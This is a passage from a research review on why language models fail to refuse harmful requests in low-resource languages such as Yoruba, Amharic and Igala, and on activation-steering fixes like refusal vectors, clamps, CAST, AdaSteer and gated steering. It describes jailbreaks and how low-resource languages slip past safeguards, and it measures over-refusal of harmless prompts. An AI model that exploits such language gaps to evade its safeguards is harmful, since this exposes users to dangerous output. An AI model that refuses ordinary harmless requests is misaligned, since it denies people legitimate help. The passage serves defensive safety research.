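Balani and Panda wrote their study partly as a reply to Aziz and colleagues, whose harmless prompts are everyday instructions. They argue that a high AUC on such prompts doesn't show whether a model's representation of harm is weak or intact, because even a weak one is enough to separate a request for malware from a request for a recipe. Surface features also make the two kinds of prompt easier to separate. A classifier given only the length of each prompt separated harmful prompts from everyday instructions with an AUC of 0.688, but its AUC fell to 0.534 when the harmless prompts were worded like harmful ones.

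Balani and Panda's classifier in Qwen fell to near chance in Amharic with look-alike prompts, so Amharic resembles language A with one set of harmless prompts and language B with the other. They found much the same in a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, where the AUC on look-alike prompts was 0.547 in Amharic, close to chance, and 0.767 in Swahili. The Swahili figure is consistent with a shortfall, since harmful prompts still usually rank above harmless ones.

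One possible cause is that models split words in some languages into many tokens, which could dilute the information that reaches the end of the prompt. Qwen uses 8.2 tokens per English word in Telugu, 5.2 in Amharic and 1.1 in Mandarin. But it also uses 5.3 in Hindi, where the AUC fell by only 0.069, so splitting can't be the whole explanation.

The objection weakens the claim in the title of Aziz and colleagues' paper that these are not representation failures, but it doesn't refute their more careful statement that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. Even a rough distinction between crime and cooking is also useful in practice, because people mostly send chat models everyday instructions.

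### Recognising harm and refusing

Both explanations so far treat refusal as position along one direction, but a model could recognise harm without refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of two distinct signals, one at the last token of the user's request and the other at the last token of the chat template that follows it.

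Zhao and colleagues compared harmful prompts that the model had answered and harmless prompts that it had refused. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harm, so the harmful prompts that the model answered lay closer to harmful prompts that it refused. At the end of the template, the activations grouped by behaviour, so the same prompts lay closer to harmless prompts that the model answered. Zhao and colleagues also observed that removing the template tokens makes a model refuse far fewer harmful requests, so these tokens seem to matter for the decision.

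Zhao and colleagues take a difference-in-means at the end of the request and call it the harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, but adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests. To show that the two directions do different things, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as making a cake, it normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

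The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because a direction that merely caused refusals would not be expected to produce "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. A reader of the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by promoting words that express refusal. If so, the model might have answered "No" to the cake question regardless of whether it represented the cake as harmful. Consistent with this explanation, adding the refusal direction also produced "No" when the request was for a bomb, which is very unlikely to mean that the model represented the bomb as harmless.

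These experiments used English prompts, but they suggest that a model might represent a Swahili request as harmful by the end of the request and then fail to turn this into a refusal signal over the template tokens. Kompella and Mahajan's finding in Sarvam-30B, that the harmfulness direction is almost at right angles to the change that accompanies refusal, also suggests that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps. *HARC* (2026), which proposes tying the harmfulness and refusal directions together, also distinguishes the two and measures them at the same two tokens.

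Aziz and colleagues measured only the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect the decision whether to refuse more than the harmfulness of the prompt. They therefore can't show whether a weak projection there comes from weak recognition of harm or from a failure to carry a strong harm signal to the final token. Their high AUC shows that some of the information about harm reaches that token. Unrefused harmful prompts can lie closer to answered prompts than to refused ones and still rank above most harmless prompts.

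### From Turkish to Guaraní

Ifebi and colleagues used their matched pairs of prompts to look for both kinds of failure. They divided their 18 languages into four tiers. The first two include English, Spanish, Arabic and Korean, and the third consists of Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. The fourth, their lowest-resource group, includes Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní. The results below are for plain translations of the prompts.

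In the first two tiers, Llama, Qwen and Aya separated harmful from harmless prompts well and mostly refused the harmful ones. In the third tier, the separation was weaker, but a classifier trained in each language still distinguished the two groups with an AUC of at least 0.85. Yet the models' compliance with harmful prompts was often high. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models represent the harm but the signal doesn't reach the refusal threshold. This AUC is stronger evidence for the shortfall explanation than one based on everyday instructions, because the matched prompts remove most of the easy cues.

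The problem in the fourth tier looks more like weak separation, since classifiers for Yoruba and Zulu performed near chance in late layers. In Guaraní, an Indigenous language spoken mainly in Paraguay, the silhouette score was near zero or negative at every layer in all three models. A negative score means a typical prompt is closer to the other group than to its own.

Swahili fits neither description. The Swahili classifier did well, as in the rest of the third tier, but harmful and harmless prompts had almost the same position along the shared refusal direction. The models seem to hold information about harm in Swahili that the refusal direction doesn't capture. Adding a fixed amount of that direction would then move both groups together, as in language B, even though the model could in principle tell them apart. However, Gemma, which Ifebi and colleagues didn't test, refuses 86% of harmful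 Swahili prompts and 1% of harmless ones in Aziz and colleagues' data.

Ifebi and colleagues also sorted the failures by where they arise. A failure is upstream if the model represents harm too weakly, downstream if it represents harm well but the refusal signal is suppressed, and mixed if both are weak. Most were mixed, a few in the fourth tier were upstream, and none were downstream. This fits poorly with the "action failure" in the title of Aziz and colleagues' paper, since a pure action failure would be downstream. However, the sorting depends on a questionable threshold, which the researchers set at 0.95 for all three models even though the gap between harmful and harmless English prompts along their main refusal direction was 9.7 units in Qwen and only 2.8 in Llama.

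It is also unclear whether stronger recognition of harm leads to stronger refusal. Ifebi and colleagues measured the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the end of the template, as Zhao and colleagues did. Across languages, the correlation between the two was 0.53 in Qwen, but −0.68 in Llama and −0.79 in Aya. All three should be positive if refusal simply grew with recognised harm. The study is correlational, so it can't show how strengthening the harm signal would affect refusal.

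### The disagreement over Yoruba

The two studies differ most clearly on Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues find that the AUC stays far above chance in Yoruba, while Ifebi and colleagues find almost nothing left to detect in late layers. Both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on prompts translated with Google Translate, so the choice of models or translation service can't explain the disagreement.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two studies used different kinds of harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues compared harmful prompts with everyday instructions, while Ifebi and colleagues used pairs that differ only in a few words, such as a letter that encourages violence and one that encourages peace. Balani and Panda didn't test Yoruba, but when they changed the harmless prompts in Amharic, they found a drop large enough to explain the disagreement.

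Matched pairs are also more vulnerable to bad translation. If the translation loses the word for "violence", the two letters become nearly identical, and no classifier could separate them. A request for malware with one mistranslated word, by contrast, still looks nothing like a request for a recipe. The evidence on translation quality is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues measured the similarity between harmful prompts and their back-translations from Yoruba at 72.4 out of 100, while Aziz and colleagues measured it at 91.8, although both used Google Translate and the same type of similarity score.

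The studies also looked at different depths. Aziz and colleagues took their projections from the layer where ablation worked best (layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen), while the near-chance results of Ifebi and colleagues come from late layers. A model might separate harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts in its middle layers and lose the distinction before it answers. Neither study tests this directly. A test would need to compare the same prompts at both depths.

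The refusal rates suggest that Ifebi and colleagues are closer to the truth about Qwen. Even with everyday instructions as the harmless prompts, Qwen refuses 43.5% of harmful Yoruba prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its behaviour barely reflects whatever information about harm its activations contain. Gemma clearly does respond to harm in Yoruba, refusing 66.6% of harmful prompts, though it also refuses 30.4% of harmless ones. Llama is in between, with a low refusal rate on both.

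### Which explanation fits which model

The most direct way to tell a shortfall from weak separation is to push prompts toward refusal and see whether the model then refuses the right ones. Aziz and colleagues did this in the six low-resource languages with a steering method that adds the refusal direction only to prompts a classifier labels harmful. The push was larger than the typical distance between harmful and harmless prompts in high-resource languages, so it should have made up most shortfalls. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts with each outcome.

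| Model | Refused | Labelled harmful and pushed, but not refused | Labelled harmless and not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.8 | 0.6 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 26.2 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6 | 25.3 | 12.0 |

The shortfall explanation fits Gemma well. After the push, Gemma almost always refused harmful prompts, and nearly all the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had missed. Before the intervention, it already refused harmful prompts far more often than harmless ones in Swahili, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala. The evidence is less clear for Amharic and Yoruba, where Gemma also refused many harmless prompts. None of these studies tested Gemma in any of the six languages with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

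Llama has both problems. A shortfall best explains why it fails to refuse in Swahili, since it refuses fewer than 1% of harmless Swahili prompts. However, Ifebi and colleagues found a near-zero gap in Swahili with matched prompts, which counts against this explanation. Oppong and colleagues found that Swahili is also the only language in which Llama retains a substantial part of the English direction. In Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala, Llama probably has both a shortfall and weaker separation. Weak separation is the better explanation for Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní in Llama, Qwen and Aya, though only Ifebi and colleagues tested Zulu and Guaraní.

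Neither explanation is enough for Qwen. In Amharic, the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of harmful prompts, so the activations contained enough information to tell most of them from everyday instructions. Yet Qwen still didn't refuse 52.1% of all harmful Amharic prompts after the push. That shouldn't happen in the simple picture with a threshold at 5, where the model refuses any prompt that moves past the threshold.

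Qwen may need a larger push in Amharic than in other languages, or refusal in Amharic may depend on other directions the push didn't change. Qwen may also be unable to write an intelligible refusal in Amharic. The judge counted garbled text as a failure to refuse, so some of the answers it counted this way may have contained nothing harmful. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* found that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. If Qwen understands Amharic that poorly, moving its activations toward refusal would not enable it to write a refusal in Amharic.

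## Pushing every prompt toward refusal with an English vector

If a model's activations for harmful prompts in another language fall short of the refusal region, the simplest fix is to add a refusal vector computed from English to the activations for every prompt. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model, collect harmful prompts in the target language or find native speakers to label them. This matters most for languages like Igala, which has over two million speakers in Nigeria and, according to Faruna, had no previous coverage in AI safety research.

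The method works best when harmful and harmless prompts in a language are already far apart along the refusal direction but are all too low on it, as in the invented language A, where a shift of 3 almost solved the problem. Wang and colleagues, and separately Ivanova, found that adding the English vector makes real models refuse in other languages, but the method is of little use if it also makes a model refuse many harmless prompts.

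A push that suits English may be too strong in other languages. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found that the difference-in-means vector at layer 11 was 37.4 units long in English but only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. The English and Indian directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.90, so adding the whole English vector would move a Hindi prompt 0.90 × 37.4 ≈ 34 units along the Hindi direction. That would take the average harmless prompt past the average harmful one. However, a weaker push may lose its effect before the output. When Kompella and Mahajan added the direction at layer 10 in a single pass, its effect on the probability of refusal words disappeared in later layers.

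### Toward refusal or toward English

A developer could also move prompts toward the region where English prompts lie, without using a refusal direction at all. Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, looked for a vector v such that

activation in English ≈ activation in the other language + v

for prompts with the same meaning. One version of their method minimises the squared distance between the two sides, and the best vector by that measure is the average difference between the English activations and the others. A second version, which usually worked better, adjusts v until English responses become more likely than responses in the other language. Both need paired text in the two languages. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples per language.

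Across ten languages, the second version raised Aya-23-8B's average maths score from 32.6% to 38.6%, slightly above the 37.6% it reached when Google Translate first translated the questions into English. Llama-2-7B's score rose from 19.6% to 22.9%, below the 25.0% it reached with translation. The other tests covered common-sense reasoning, inference, school exams and general knowledge. None of the tests involved harmful requests, so the study doesn't show whether such a shift restores refusal.

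The earlier two-dimensional example shows why it might not. The English means were (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, and those in the other language were (8.5, 0) and (7, −2). The average difference between the languages is v = (−5.25, 4), and adding it moves the second pair of means to (3.25, 4) and (1.75, 2). The prompts are then centred where the English ones are, but the harmful mean's projection on the refusal direction has only risen from 5.1 to 5.15, while the English harmful mean's is 6.4. If the model refuses prompts whose projection is above 6, it still answers the average harmful prompt. Adding half of the English refusal vector instead of v would raise the harmful mean's projection from 5.1 to 7.6 and the harmless mean's from 2.6 to 5.1, so the model would refuse the average harmful prompt and still answer the average harmless one.

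Still, the gains in maths suggest that later layers make better use of a prompt once it resembles an English one. They might then also detect harm better, which a refusal vector can't achieve. But the vector meant for Japanese lowered Llama-2-7B's maths score on English questions from 32.0% to 24.8%, so a system would need to detect a prompt's language before applying a vector. The shift can also change the language of the answer. In one example from Mahmoud and colleagues, the steered model answered a Portuguese exam question in English.

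### A floor under every prompt

Faruna's method, LSR-Anchoring, returns to the refusal direction but sets a minimum for the projection in place of a fixed push. Faruna computed a difference-in-means from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts and scaled it to a unit vector u. At one layer, the method changes each activation x to

x′ = x + max(0, α − uᵀx) u

where α is the minimum. An activation whose projection is already above α stays as it is. For any other activation, the new projection is

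uᵀx′ = uᵀx + (α − uᵀx) uᵀu = α

because u has length 1. This operation, called a clamp, has the advantage that it leaves alone harmful English prompts that already project strongly, while plain addition would push them further still.

The disadvantage is that every prompt below the floor ends at exactly α. With α = 6, prompts at 1 and 5 both move to 6, so their values along the direction can no longer be used to tell which was harmful. Adding 3 to each would have moved them to 4 and 8 and preserved the difference.

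In the simple picture where a model refuses above a threshold, a clamp can therefore never produce selective refusal. Language A, for example, has a threshold of 5. A floor of 4.9 pushes no additional prompts over it, so the model still refuses 16% of harmful prompts. A floor of 5.1 pushes every prompt over it, so the model refuses everything. Plain addition made refusal almost perfectly selective in the same language.

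Llama-3-8B behaved similarly. With the clamp on, it refused far more harmful prompts in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, but it also refused between 98% and 100% of the harmless ones. In Igala, this happened even at α = 2, the weakest setting Faruna tried, so a weaker one might have made the model refuse fewer harmless prompts.

Other models didn't collapse in this way, so the simple picture doesn't fit them. The clamp changes only the component of the activation along u, and later layers can still use the rest to tell a request for a weapon from a request for a recipe. If a model also relies on refusal directions that differ somewhat from u, the clamp removes only part of the difference between the two requests along those directions.

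### Recovery in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa

Llama-3.1-70B showed the largest gains. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts rose by 100 percentage points in Yoruba and Igala, 99 in Igbo and 96 in Hausa. But Faruna didn't measure how often this model refused harmless prompts, and a model that refused every prompt would have produced the same figures.

The Mistral-7B results are better evidence. At α = 25, the model's refusal rate on harmful Igala prompts rose by 75 percentage points, and it refused only 6% of harmless ones. In Yoruba, its refusal rate on harmful prompts rose by 25 points, and it refused 8% of harmless ones. Faruna used 50 harmless prompts, so the 6% refusal rate in Igala represents three prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%.

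For Qwen2.5-7B, Faruna reports results across the full range of steering strengths. The table shows refusal rates in percent at the strongest setting, α = 70. The last column is refusal selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones.

| Language | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, after | Selectivity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
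| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 | 45 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Swahili | 2 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Arabic | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In Igbo and Igala, refusals of harmful prompts rose a good deal, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless ones. Most of the gain in Igbo came by α = 30, when Qwen refused 51% of harmful prompts and 4% of harmless ones. In Hausa, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 29 points between α = 30 and α = 70, but refusals of harmless ones rose by 38, so selectivity fell from 14 points to 5. The abstract's statement that harmless refusal stays below 8% on Mistral and Qwen is wrong for three of the four languages in this table that Faruna counts as successes.

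Faruna also proposes that the method will work where the model refuses between 10% and 65% of harmful prompts before steering, but the table doesn't support this rule. Igala started at 2% and was one of the best cases, while Arabic started at 11% and got worse.

### Refusals that may only be confusion

Many of the added refusals were deflections, in which the model says it isn't sure of the language. A single annotator sorted 128 answers into deflections and genuine refusals. In Llama-3.1-70B, 92% of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% of those in Igala were genuine. In the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most apparent refusals were deflections, and Faruna treats the gains there as upper bounds. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and no second annotator checked the labels.

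If more than half of Mistral's refusals in Igala were deflections, the gain in genuine refusals could be below 40 points. The deflections may still have prevented harm, since a user would get no dangerous instructions, but they would also mislead the user into thinking the language was the problem. The steering seems to have triggered them mainly when the model detected some sign of harm. Mistral turned down at least three-quarters of harmful Igala prompts and only 6% of harmless ones, while a model that just couldn't read Igala would have deflected both about equally often.

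Before steering, Faruna's Qwen2.5-7B also refused unusually few harmful prompts, only 1% in Yoruba and 11% in Arabic. The compliance rates that Wang and colleagues measured in the model of the same name imply refusal rates of about 26% and 84%. Different prompts can hardly explain a gap as large as the one in Arabic. Faruna may have used a version of Qwen without chat training, a different prompt template, or a detector that misses refusals outside English. The decoding settings could also matter, since Faruna set the repetition penalty to 2.5, far above the usual 1.0 to 1.2, and a penalty that high can garble text. Whatever the cause, Qwen's gains are measured from a much lower refusal rate than other researchers found.

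### One feature in place of the whole vector

To stop Llama-3-8B from refusing everything, Faruna replaced the English difference-in-means with the direction of a single sparse autoencoder feature. Faruna chose the feature that responded most strongly to harmful English prompts and not at all to harmless ones. A single feature should carry less of the prompts' subject and style than a difference-in-means. The table compares the two directions, with gains in percentage points and the other figures in percent.

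| Language | Harmful refused before | Gain, English vector | Harmless refused, English vector | Gain, single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 14 | 81 | 100 | 6 |
| Hausa | 22 | 82 | 98 | 53 |
| Igbo | 30 | 80 | 100 | 70 |
| Igala | 16 | 81 | 100 | 62 |
| Swahili | 46 | 62 | 100 | 20 |
| Arabic | 90 | 21 | 96 | −48 |

In Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Arabic, the starting rate plus the gain from the English vector comes to between 104% and 111%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. Either the gains come from runs with lower starting rates, or the table contains errors. The finding of near-total refusal on harmless prompts still holds because it doesn't depend on the starting rates.

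The single feature did almost nothing in Yoruba but worked well in Hausa, Igbo and Igala, provided that it didn't also make the model refuse harmless prompts. Faruna reports a harmless refusal rate of zero, but the next sentence says that the experiment didn't measure it. Faruna infers the zero from the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, which the single feature changed much less than the English vector did, and holds that a KL divergence below 1 rules out mass refusal. But the divergence was 1.35 in Igala and 2.35 in Igbo, the two languages with the best results, so the argument doesn't cover them. Faruna's data also contradict the rule, because in Qwen the divergence for Hausa was only 0.49 when the model refused half of the harmless prompts.

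*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that amplifying the features that mediate refusal made a model more resistant to attacks, including multi-turn attacks, but lowered its performance on many benchmarks, even on safe inputs.

### What general tests miss

Faruna reports that steering lowers accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, by less than 0.35 percentage points at every effective strength, but the detailed results show a loss of 0.98 points for Mistral. That is about six questions out of 572 and could easily be chance. However, Faruna measured it at α = 2, while the gains in Igala and Yoruba came at α = 25. Qwen lost 0.35 points at α = 40, but its gains came mostly at α = 70. Llama-3.1-70B has no steered MMLU score. Faruna infers from "near-zero" KL divergence that the model kept its abilities, but the reported values are between 2.58 and 3.53, above Faruna's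 own limit of 2.5.

Even a properly matched MMLU score would prove little. At α = 2, Llama-3-8B lost only 0.28 points on MMLU but refused every harmless Igala prompt. Researchers usually score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, so a model can be marked correct on a question that it would refuse to discuss. The questions are also in English, so they don't measure how the steering affects people who write in Igala.

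### Arabic

Faruna describes Arabic as a failure on every model and at every strength, and warns developers not to use the method for it. Refusals of harmful Arabic prompts fell by 20 points in Llama-3.1-70B and from 11% to 1% in Qwen. In Llama-3-8B, they fell by 83 points with the single feature at its strongest. The English vector raised them by 21 points in Llama-3-8B, which contradicts the claim that it lowers refusal on every model. But the model also refused 96% of harmless prompts, so the vector would not be a usable safeguard.

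The proposed explanation is that Arabic keeps its safety representations in a different region of activation space. Faruna measures this as

drift = 1 − cos(mean English activation, mean Arabic activation)

with both means taken over harmful prompts. Arabic has a drift of 0.90. But Yoruba and Swahili have 0.95, and refusals rose in both. The measure also compares the means themselves and not the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, so two languages can have parallel refusal directions and still score high on it.

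A mismatch peculiar to Arabic is unlikely, because Arabic was among the languages in which refusal collapsed when Wang and colleagues removed the English vector. Faruna argues in a conference abstract that the starting refusal rate cannot explain the failure either, since the method fails both in Llama-3, which refuses 80% to 90% of harmful Arabic prompts without steering, and in Qwen, which refuses 11%. The remaining explanations include the choice of vector and layer. Faruna chose layer 12 after pilot runs to find the clearest transfer across the languages as a whole, and another layer might have suited Arabic better. The scoring may also have missed refusals that the steered models gave in broken Arabic or in another language.

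### Whether the vector should come from English

A vector computed from Arabic prompts might have worked better in Arabic, and Faruna recommends trying one. The closest test so far is in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026), which studies a different vector, the assistant axis. This axis runs from a model's activations when it plays a character, such as a pirate, to its activations when it answers as its usual self. Pushing a model toward the assistant end makes it less willing to adopt a harmful persona.

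They computed the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish, and languages with more web text had more similar axes. Sampling noise explains little of this. Two independent estimates of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886 and two of the English axis 0.969, so correcting for noise would raise the Swahili figure only to

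0.378 / √(0.886 × 0.969) ≈ 0.41

Yoo and colleagues then gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, each with instructions to play an amoral chatbot, and steered it along either the English axis or the language's own. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Steering it toward the assistant end cut this to 22.9% at the highest strength. The language's own axis reduced harmful help slightly more than the English one at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant at only one, where it was 1.8 points. When they steered the model away from the assistant end, the language's own axis produced 2.1 points more harmful help than the English one.

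So quite different axes had nearly the same effect on average. The difference could be larger in Swahili, and the assistant axis isn't a refusal direction. But the result is consistent with the evidence that similarity doesn't reliably predict how well a vector transfers. Yoo and colleagues also cite *BabelSteering*, a 2026 paper by Stein and colleagues, as showing that English refusal directions can increase refusal of harmful requests across languages.

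For other kinds of behaviour, the source language can matter more. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares two vectors for steering the tone of a model's text, one computed from word lists in several languages and the other from an English list alone. In Gemma-3, the multilingual vector did consistently better in lower-resource languages such as Icelandic, where the English vector succeeded 62.3% of the time. In English, the multilingual vector's success rate was only slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.0%.

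The assistant-axis study found a bigger problem with strength than with direction. Activation capping, an earlier method for this axis, keeps the projection from falling below a floor, as Faruna's clamp does, and sets that floor using English conversations. Yoo and colleagues compared the floor with the average projection of ordinary, harmless answers in each language. The average was above the floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages, and it tended to be furthest below in those with the least web text. A floor set in English would therefore alter a typical harmless conversation in every language except English, most of all in the languages the method is supposed to help. Yoo and colleagues suggest setting the floor separately for each language. This would require text in the target language, which gives up part of the method's main advantage, but ordinary questions would be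 enough to find where harmless answers lie.

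## Steering only the prompts judged harmful

Applying a push or floor to every prompt tends to make a model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. A developer can limit this side effect with a gate, a classifier that uses the model's activations to select which prompts to steer.

In the invented language B, harmful and harmless prompts have nearly the same projections on the refusal direction, and a uniform shift of 3.75 made the model refuse 60% of harmful prompts and 40% of harmless ones. Suppose a classifier that uses the rest of the activation flags 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. Adding 7 to the projections of only the flagged prompts would make the model refuse about 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. A classifier that used only the projection on the refusal direction would do no better than the uniform shift, because it would rank the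 prompts in the same order. In a language like B, gating the shift with a classifier therefore helps only if the activations contain information about harm that isn't in that projection.

### CAST: a threshold for steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called CAST in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. It uses one vector, the condition vector c, to detect harmful prompts, and another to push the model toward refusal on only those prompts. To find c, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with an everyday instruction. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and took the direction along which these averages varied most.

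The method scores a prompt by the cosine similarity between its activation x and the projection of x onto c. Apart from a squashing function that Lee and colleagues apply to the projection, this simplifies to

score = |cᵀx| / (|c| |x|)

A search over the training prompts then picks a layer, a threshold, and whether to steer when the score is above or below that threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model built on Llama 3, CAST steers when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048. It checks the score once, while the model processes the prompt, and if the score meets the condition, it adds the refusal vector throughout the answer.

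The table shows results on English prompts for four of the seven models tested. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Model | No steering | Every prompt steered | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
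| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |

The gate loses some refusals of harmful prompts but prevents nearly all the extra refusals of harmless ones. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses a similar design in Falcon-Mamba, with one direction for detecting harm and another for steering.

The useful threshold differs between models. It was between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 in Zephyr. A gate can also misclassify prompts unlike those in its training data. In *AlphaSteer* (2025), CAST lowered accuracy on two sets of maths problems to 0% in all three models tested, apparently because it classed the problems as harmful. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B had solved 81% of the easier set. If a gate is fitted on English, prompts in a new language may differ just as much from its training data.

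### AdaSteer: a strength for each prompt

*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a steering strength calculated for each prompt. It mainly targets jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals.

They compute two differences of means. The rejection direction, d_R, runs from harmful prompts that the model answered to harmful prompts that it refused. The other direction, d_H, runs from harmful prompts that it answered to harmless prompts that it answered. A prompt has a position along each, p_R and p_H, measured from the average answered harmful prompt. Two linear rules turn the positions into strengths:

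λ_R = w_R p_R + b_R

λ_H = w_H p_H + b_H

To fit the rules, Zhao, Guo and colleagues recorded how much steering it took to make the model refuse harmful prompts it had answered, or answer harmless prompts it had refused. The activation then becomes

x′ = x + λ_R d_R + λ_H v, where v = d_R (d_Rᵀ d_H)

Since v is parallel to d_R, both terms move the activation along the same line, and d_H affects only how far the activation moves. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmless prompts from XSTest had an average λ_R of 0.08, which is within the range for jailbreaks. But their λ_H averaged 0.32, compared with 0.10 or less for every type of jailbreak, and this higher λ_H moved them back toward being answered.

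On a set of attacks in several languages, AdaSteer raised the share that Qwen2.5-7B resisted from 14% to 90%, while CAST lowered it to 9%. In Gemma-2-9B, AdaSteer raised the share from 1% to 86%. However, Zhao, Guo and colleagues checked for refusals of harmless prompts only in English. When Aziz and colleagues ran AdaSteer with its original training data in Amharic, Qwen refused 71.9% of harmful prompts and 81.6% of harmless ones.

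The rule for λ_R may explain this. It pushes harder on prompts that lie further from refusal, and prompts in low-resource languages often have smaller projections. A rule fitted mostly on English could therefore push hard on harmless Amharic prompts too.

### The few-shot gate

Aziz and colleagues designed their own gate for languages in which a model still represents harm but often fails to refuse. It works only at the layer where ablating their pooled direction removed the most refusals.

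They start with ten high-resource languages and compute a harmfulness direction in each from 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They scale the ten directions to length 1 and find ten perpendicular axes that span the same space, b₁ to b₁₀. Any activation x can then be described by ten numbers:

z = (b₁ᵀx, …, b₁₀ᵀx)

This rank-10 subspace keeps everything the ten directions span, including differences between languages that a single average direction would lose. Averaged over models and amounts of target-language data, the classifier's F1 was 0.810 with ten axes and 0.776 with one. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most harmful prompts with few false alarms.

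Next, they fit a logistic regression that combines the ten numbers into one score:

g = wᵀz + c

The gate classifies a prompt as harmful if g is above a threshold τ. Aziz and colleagues set τ with up to 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, choosing the value with the best F1. If they have no target-language examples, they use the high-resource prompts. Given the same training data, this small classifier was competitive with the larger multilingual harm classifier in *OMNIGUARD* (2025).

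The gate then changes the activation in one of two ways. With u as the unit vector along the pooled high-resource direction,

judged harmful: x′ = x + λu

judged harmless: x′ = x − u(uᵀx)

So the gate steers in both directions, adding refusal to some prompts and ablating it from all the others. The size of the push comes from the high-resource projections:

λ = upper quartile for harmful prompts − lower quartile for harmless prompts

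In the earlier invented example, English projections averaged 8 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The upper quartile for harmful prompts is then about 8.7 and the lower quartile for harmless ones about 0.3, so λ is about 8.3. A typical harmful prompt in language A moves from 4 to 12.3, far above the refusal threshold of 5. A harmless prompt at 0 that the classifier misjudges as harmful moves to 8.3, so the model refuses it. Any prompt judged harmless moves to 0, and the model answers it. Because the push is so large, the classifier's decision alone determines whether the model refuses.

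### Selectivity in six languages

Aziz and colleagues compared the methods in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They adapted CAST and AdaSteer to use the same high-resource data and the same 32 examples per class in each target language. The table gives averages over the six languages and three models, with selectivity in percentage points.

| Method | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Selectivity |
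|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| CAST | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |
| Few-shot gate | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |

CAST raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts equally, so it was no more selective than the unsteered models. AdaSteer made selectivity much worse, though this seems partly due to the adaptation. With its original training data, its selectivity averages 29.4, still lower than without steering. The few-shot gate raised selectivity by 20.5 points, because refusals of harmful prompts rose by 23.3 points and refusals of harmless ones by only 2.8.

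The benefit of target-language examples depended on the model, as the selectivity figures show.

| Model | No steering | High-resource data only | With 32 target examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma got most of the gain without any examples in the target language. In Llama, the gate made results worse until it had such examples, and they have to come from the language where the gate will be used. Llama's classifier had an average F1 of 0.804 when it was calibrated and tested in the same low-resource language, but 0.628 when the two languages differed. In Gemma, the scores were 0.912 and 0.908, so a developer could calibrate the gate in Khmer and use it in Swahili.

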